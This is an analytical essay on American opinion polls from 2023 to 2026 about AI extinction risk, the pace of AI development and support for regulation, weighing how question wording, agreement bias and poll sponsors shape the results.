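Rethink Priorities objected in 2023 that "concerned" is ambiguous, because a respondent might be reporting how probable extinction seems, how terrible it would be, or how anxious it makes them. YouGov's results support the objection. In the second April poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. AI came fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood. People evidently didn't take "concerned" to mean just "likely", so the 46% who said they were concerned can't be read as the share who expect extinction.

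Agreement bias could also inflate the results, since some people may say they are concerned about whatever a pollster mentions. In YouGov's poll, 10% of respondents were concerned about all nine causes, including aliens. If none of them meant it, the share concerned about AI would fall from 46% to 36%. Milder agreement bias could account for more of the 46%, because another 15% of respondents were concerned about aliens but not about all nine causes.

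Young adults' answers deserve particular suspicion. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, but the age gap on alien invasion was about as large. Young people may be readier to imagine unusual disasters, or some of the "young" respondents may be like the bogus ones Pew found on opt-in panels, who tend to answer yes whatever the question. YouGov found no age gap on nuclear weapons and world war, which suggests that indiscriminate agreement is not the whole explanation.

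Concern was also higher among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among people who never used them (37%). The two groups gave almost identical answers about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the frequent users were not simply agreeing with everything. In the late 2024 survey, concern was also higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. The worry therefore does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology.

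Rethink Priorities tried to separate emotion from expectation by asking how much people worry in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72% worry little or not at all. Since those effects would include extinction, the share who often worry about it is at most roughly 28%. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction. Most people who worry may find more ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, easier to picture.

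Rethink Priorities then checked whether people were hiding or exaggerating their views by asking how many other Americans they thought would call extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, because people are often franker about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who called it that likely themselves. This gives no sign that respondents overstated their fears to seem well informed. A few may have understated them to avoid looking foolish, but Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people may also have just guessed badly.

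Rethink Priorities' survey is good evidence that YouGov's 46% does not measure how many Americans are frightened or expect to die. It is weaker evidence about which change in the questionnaire mattered, because Rethink Priorities used time limits, a different scale and respondents from Prolific all at once, and adjusted the results with a statistical model. A split-sample experiment would isolate the effect of the wording, but the one YouGov ran that month tested a question on pausing AI development, not the one on extinction.

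YouGov tested whether earlier questions had made people more concerned about extinction. In its first poll, the extinction question came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, which cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these questions frightened people. For the second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question after the extinction one, listed AI alongside eight other dangers and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned that AI could end humanity.

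That answers the objection about question order. It doesn't settle what respondents mean by "concerned", since people who consistently misread a question will give steady answers. The political change since 2023 is better evidence that the answers are meaningful. Concern rose 19 points among liberals and did not rise among conservatives, which would be hard to explain if people were answering at random or agreeing out of habit. Liberals could still be expressing distrust of AI companies or of the president, which a question about extinction would also pick up.

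### Why so few people make it a priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, the share works out to about 5%. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

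Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The same poll offers some support for this argument, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

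People can sincerely believe in a danger without making it a priority. More than half of Americans put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction, for example, but they can still vote on the cost of living. A limit of two priorities also leaves little room for AI alongside the economy, health care and immigration. Still, people who firmly believe that AI will probably kill everyone should give it at least a little more priority, and those who expressed that belief in this poll barely did. Many of the 27% probably hold the belief loosely and find it plausible when a pollster raises it.

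People rate AI as much more important when they don't have to choose between issues. In a survey from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. They also note that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections, so AI may be becoming more important to voters for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

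### The polls of September 2026

The highest recent figures all date from September, when alarm about AI was unusually public. Early that month, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. The *New York Times* covered it on 12 September, and Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September and introduced them by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

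Between June and September, the headline figure rose from The Argument's 27% to Quinnipiac's 73%, but the news, the wording, the pollster and the population also changed. The wording could account for most of the difference, since AIPI got 76% three years earlier with phrasing similar to Quinnipiac's. But there was also alarm about AI in 2023. YouGov ran its first poll shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and its figure fell over the following year and a half. Industry warnings may raise these numbers temporarily.

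The closest match among the summer's polls is between The Argument's, in which 27% thought extinction likely, and Politico's, in which 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. These answers still differ in meaning, because a one-in-ten risk is significant without being likely. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean what they say, and 26% called the warnings marketing. The warnings were credible enough to influence some answers, but there are no earlier results from this poll to help estimate how many.

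Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, so that broader judgement barely changed, whatever effect the warnings had on fears about survival. A pollster could separate the effect of the news from that of the wording by giving YouGov's and Quinnipiac's questions to random halves of one sample, then repeating the test once the warnings were no longer in the news.

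Even then, some of the 73% who told Quinnipiac that AI could threaten human survival may have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI, not of machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

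## Whether people want AI regulated or slowed

Polls on regulating or slowing AI agree much more closely than the 2023 polls on extinction, whose results ranged from 4% to 76%. Between 55% and 80% of Americans choose the more cautious answer, and usually fewer than 15% choose the opposite one.

### What the polls agree on

In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace is about right and 2% said it is too slow. The Associated Press and NORC asked a similar question in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly. NORC uses a probability panel, as Pew does, so its poll is a good check on Pew's result. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. People who would otherwise have been unsure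 seem to have chosen "about right" or "too slowly" rather than adding to the majority. The industry's September warnings came between the two polls, but the share saying "too quickly" hardly changed.

Fewer people endorse a slowdown. Reuters reported that 55% of respondents in its September poll with Ipsos thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Some people may be uncomfortable with the pace but doubt that slowing down would help.

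YouGov found in spring 2026 that 75% wanted AI more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated, while 4% wanted less regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Center's previous survey, from February and March, found 65% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), which the Center treats as the same result.

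Some pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and another goal. In the 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safe and responsible development and keeping a lead over other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead. A national lead evidently appeals to more people than speed does. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many of those who preferred rules also want the lead.

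| Poll | Subject | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Pace of AI | 63% too quick | 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI | 64% too quick | 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing development | 55% good | 13% bad |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Amount of regulation | 75% more | 4% less |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Amount of regulation | 66% more | 12% less |
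| Gallup/SCSP, 2025 | Safety rules or speed | 80% rules | 9% speed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safety or a national lead | 73% safety | 23% lead |

Gallup's 80% is the highest figure in the table but not the strongest evidence of demand for new laws. "Maintain" implies that rules already exist, so people content with the current ones could also choose that answer. Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not ask which rules people had in mind. But SCSP promotes American competitiveness, so a slant towards its views would more likely have raised the 9% than the 80%.

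### Whom people trust to regulate

Most Americans who want regulation doubt that the government can provide it. In February, 67% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024.

In 2024, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government (70% to 54%), but by 2026 Democrats were more likely to (74% to 61%). The presidency changed hands in between, so some respondents were probably judging the administration. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

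Even within Pew's own surveys, the level of distrust depends heavily on wording. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a March 2025 question about trust in the U.S. to regulate AI well, on which 47% had little or no trust. That is 15 points below the 2024 result on confidence in the government and 20 points below the 2026 one. Timing cannot explain a result so far below both the earlier and later ones, and both questions went to Pew's panel. "The U.S." includes courts, states and future governments, and "some" trust is easier to grant than confidence.

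In the Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 62% of likely voters preferred standards set by the government and 24% preferred standards set by companies. Gallup let people choose more than one answer about who should write the rules, and 54% chose the government while 53% chose companies working together. The AI Policy Institute's question therefore made people pick between two options when many would accept both.

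### AIPI's three-way contest

The most detailed questions about policy come from AIPI. It compared three approaches in pairs:

| Pair | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

The standards would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research showed they would be safe. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal uses.

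The results are consistent with people preferring standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21%, a loss of two-thirds, when standards were also an option, so quoting the 63% on its own would overstate support for a ban. AIPI interprets the 63% similarly, more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

AIPI asked the same kind of question about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Given a choice between allowing a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow the centre. When the centre's AI systems had to meet safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow the centre.

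The 47% is the sum of the 21% who would have allowed even an unregulated data centre, a 19-point fall in support for the ban, and a 7-point fall in the share who were not sure. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) calls this "majority support", but 47% is not a majority.

When respondents could choose a regulated alternative, the ban on data centres kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. Opposition to nearby data centres seems firmer, perhaps because rules for AI models don't reduce noise or electricity bills. It is hard to tell which safeguard persuaded people, since AIPI's list ranged from security standards to retraining for workers who lose their jobs.

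### Whether AIPI ran split-sample experiments

AIPI says it tested several subjects in different framings "using split-sample experiments", in which random halves of a sample get different wordings, but its published results do not support this. The AI Policy Institute topline marks two background questions, but none of the AI questions, as asked of only some respondents. The crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026), which break each answer down by group, list all 1,007 respondents as answering each of the three pairs above and every question on data centres.

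The same people therefore answered one version after another, so the 19-point fall cannot come from a difference between two samples. But people who have just turned down an unregulated data centre know the purpose of the next question and may try to answer consistently. If AIPI used the printed order, respondents also saw an intervening question about the safeguards before weighing them against a ban. In that question, they preferred the safeguards to an unregulated data centre by 73% to 6%.

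The same problem affects AIPI's claim that support for federal oversight holds up when the wording changes. AIPI counts eight framings, with support ranging from 59% for government testing focused on national security to 78% for mandatory standards. But each framing also describes a different policy. A test of wording alone would keep the policy the same and give each wording to a different random group.

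### How wording changes the result on state laws

In YouGov's spring poll, 31% supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. Two months later, only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.

YouGov asked people whether they supported or opposed blocking states from regulating AI. AIPI offered three positions, and half of its respondents chose the middle one, that states may regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". Someone who wants a single national law could support blocking the states in YouGov's poll and choose the middle position in AIPI's. The samples also differed, but the middle position is the obvious reason for the gap between the results.

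Either side can also claim a majority by counting that middle position as its own. AIPI adds it to the 20% who would let states set their own rules and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent could just as fairly add it to the 16% and report that 66% want state regulation to end once Congress acts, or sooner.

Details of the proposal matter as well. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 763 voters about blocking state AI regulation for ten years. Opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, compared with four to three in YouGov's own poll the following spring. The wider margin may reflect the earlier question's wording, which specified a long period and did not mention federal rules to fill the gap, but the polls also differed in population and date. In YouGov's own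 poll, 30% were not sure, so many people probably have no settled view.

### Whether AIPI's wording creates the majority

Critics who think AIPI's wording favours its cause could cite the 78% for standards. In describing the standards, AIPI mentioned preventing AI from "being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", but it mentioned no benefit of having no regulation, such as faster innovation or an advantage over China. AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but here it left out the objection to regulation.

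Other questions in the poll suggest that there would have been a majority without the slant, though a smaller one. When AIPI asked whether review of advanced models before release should be required or voluntary, without naming a particular danger, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. Respondents also preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight, by 68% to 20%, even when AIPI warned that too much regulation could mean red tape and slower innovation. They preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin too, and the description of the ban mentions neither bioweapons nor loss of control. However, respondents had read about bioweapons in the first policy question, which may have influenced all of these answers.

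The 65% to 22% result is also more useful than the 78% to 8% one, because policymakers are arguing over whether review should be voluntary or required. Few people in any poll want no rules at all. In Gallup's survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

AIPI's highest figures come from statements that people could only agree with, disagree with or say they were not sure about:

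- 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

Agreement bias raises such figures, but even the bad case worked out earlier would take only 3 points off the 86%. A bigger weakness is that AIPI mentioned no cost, loss of performance or argument against the off switch. It also did not say what the switch would be. The statement about Congress makes two claims but allows only one answer.

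Support was lower in the eight questions where AIPI described a proposal and gave a case for and against it before asking for a view. It ranged from 55% to 71%. Support was lowest for shared safety standards with other countries, where the case against was that China would carry on without restrictions. It was highest for a bill requiring safety tests before release, which 71% supported and 13% opposed.

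This is some evidence that support holds up after people read the other side's arguments. It would be stronger if someone neutral had written the arguments and AIPI had not always put the supporters' case first. People also read only a sentence or two on each side, far less than they would hear in a campaign over a bill.

Among voters aged 18 to 34, support often fell short of a majority after they had read the arguments for and against. In that group, 46% supported the bill on safety tests and 32% opposed it, compared with 83% and 4% of over-65s. A proposal to give the government's AI testing office a legal basis had 41% in favour and 33% against. AIPI's summary that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across age groups is therefore too strong. It is harder to say whether young voters are really so divided, because only 215 took part and opt-in panels are least reliable for this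 age group. Careless answers would also pull the results towards an even split.

### What other pollsters find

AIPI replies that it reviewed its questions for balance, used no "advocacy-push items" and published the full wording. Publishing the wording counts in its favour because critics can check each question. AIPI also concedes in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question" (AI Policy Institute). It cites its 2023 comparison with YouGov as well, but asking the same questions through another pollster cannot show whether the questions are fair.

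A better defence of AIPI's results is that pollsters with no stake in AI policy got similar ones without mentioning bioweapons. YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation, and Annenberg found that 68% thought there was "too little". The evidence that most people want more regulation therefore does not depend on AIPI. Findings of support for particular measures, such as required review before release or a temporary ban on more powerful systems, depend much more on how AIPI worded its questions.

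When opinion on an issue is still forming, as it is on data centres, a poll's sponsor can influence the result through what respondents are told before the question. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed to a data centre near their home, up 12 points in four months. In May, the polling firm RMG Research told voters that data centres power the internet used for telehealth, remote work and streaming, and then found 49% in favour of a local one and 40% opposed (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Annenberg's earlier figure of about 49% opposed was also well above RMG's 40%.

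Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned a poll in June. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters became receptive when wind and solar would supply the power. AIPI found that AI safeguards also won voters over. Both results may be true, but each sponsor tested the condition it favours, and voters may simply be responding to reassurance of any kind. Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox News Poll, says that attitudes on AI regulation "remain fluid" (Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026)).

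AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest in its study is 11 points, on export controls, but its own topline includes wider gaps. In that topline, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. On all but one of the data centre questions, the parties differed by 14 or 15 points over a ban. Other pollsters also find a wider gap than AIPI describes. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, and in Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

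Republicans and Democrats agree most on general safeguards, such as an off switch or safety standards. They differ more on whether the government should do more or stop something from being built, though even then most Republicans usually take the cautious side. The polls show more division and less trust over how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them, both of which a bill would have to settle.
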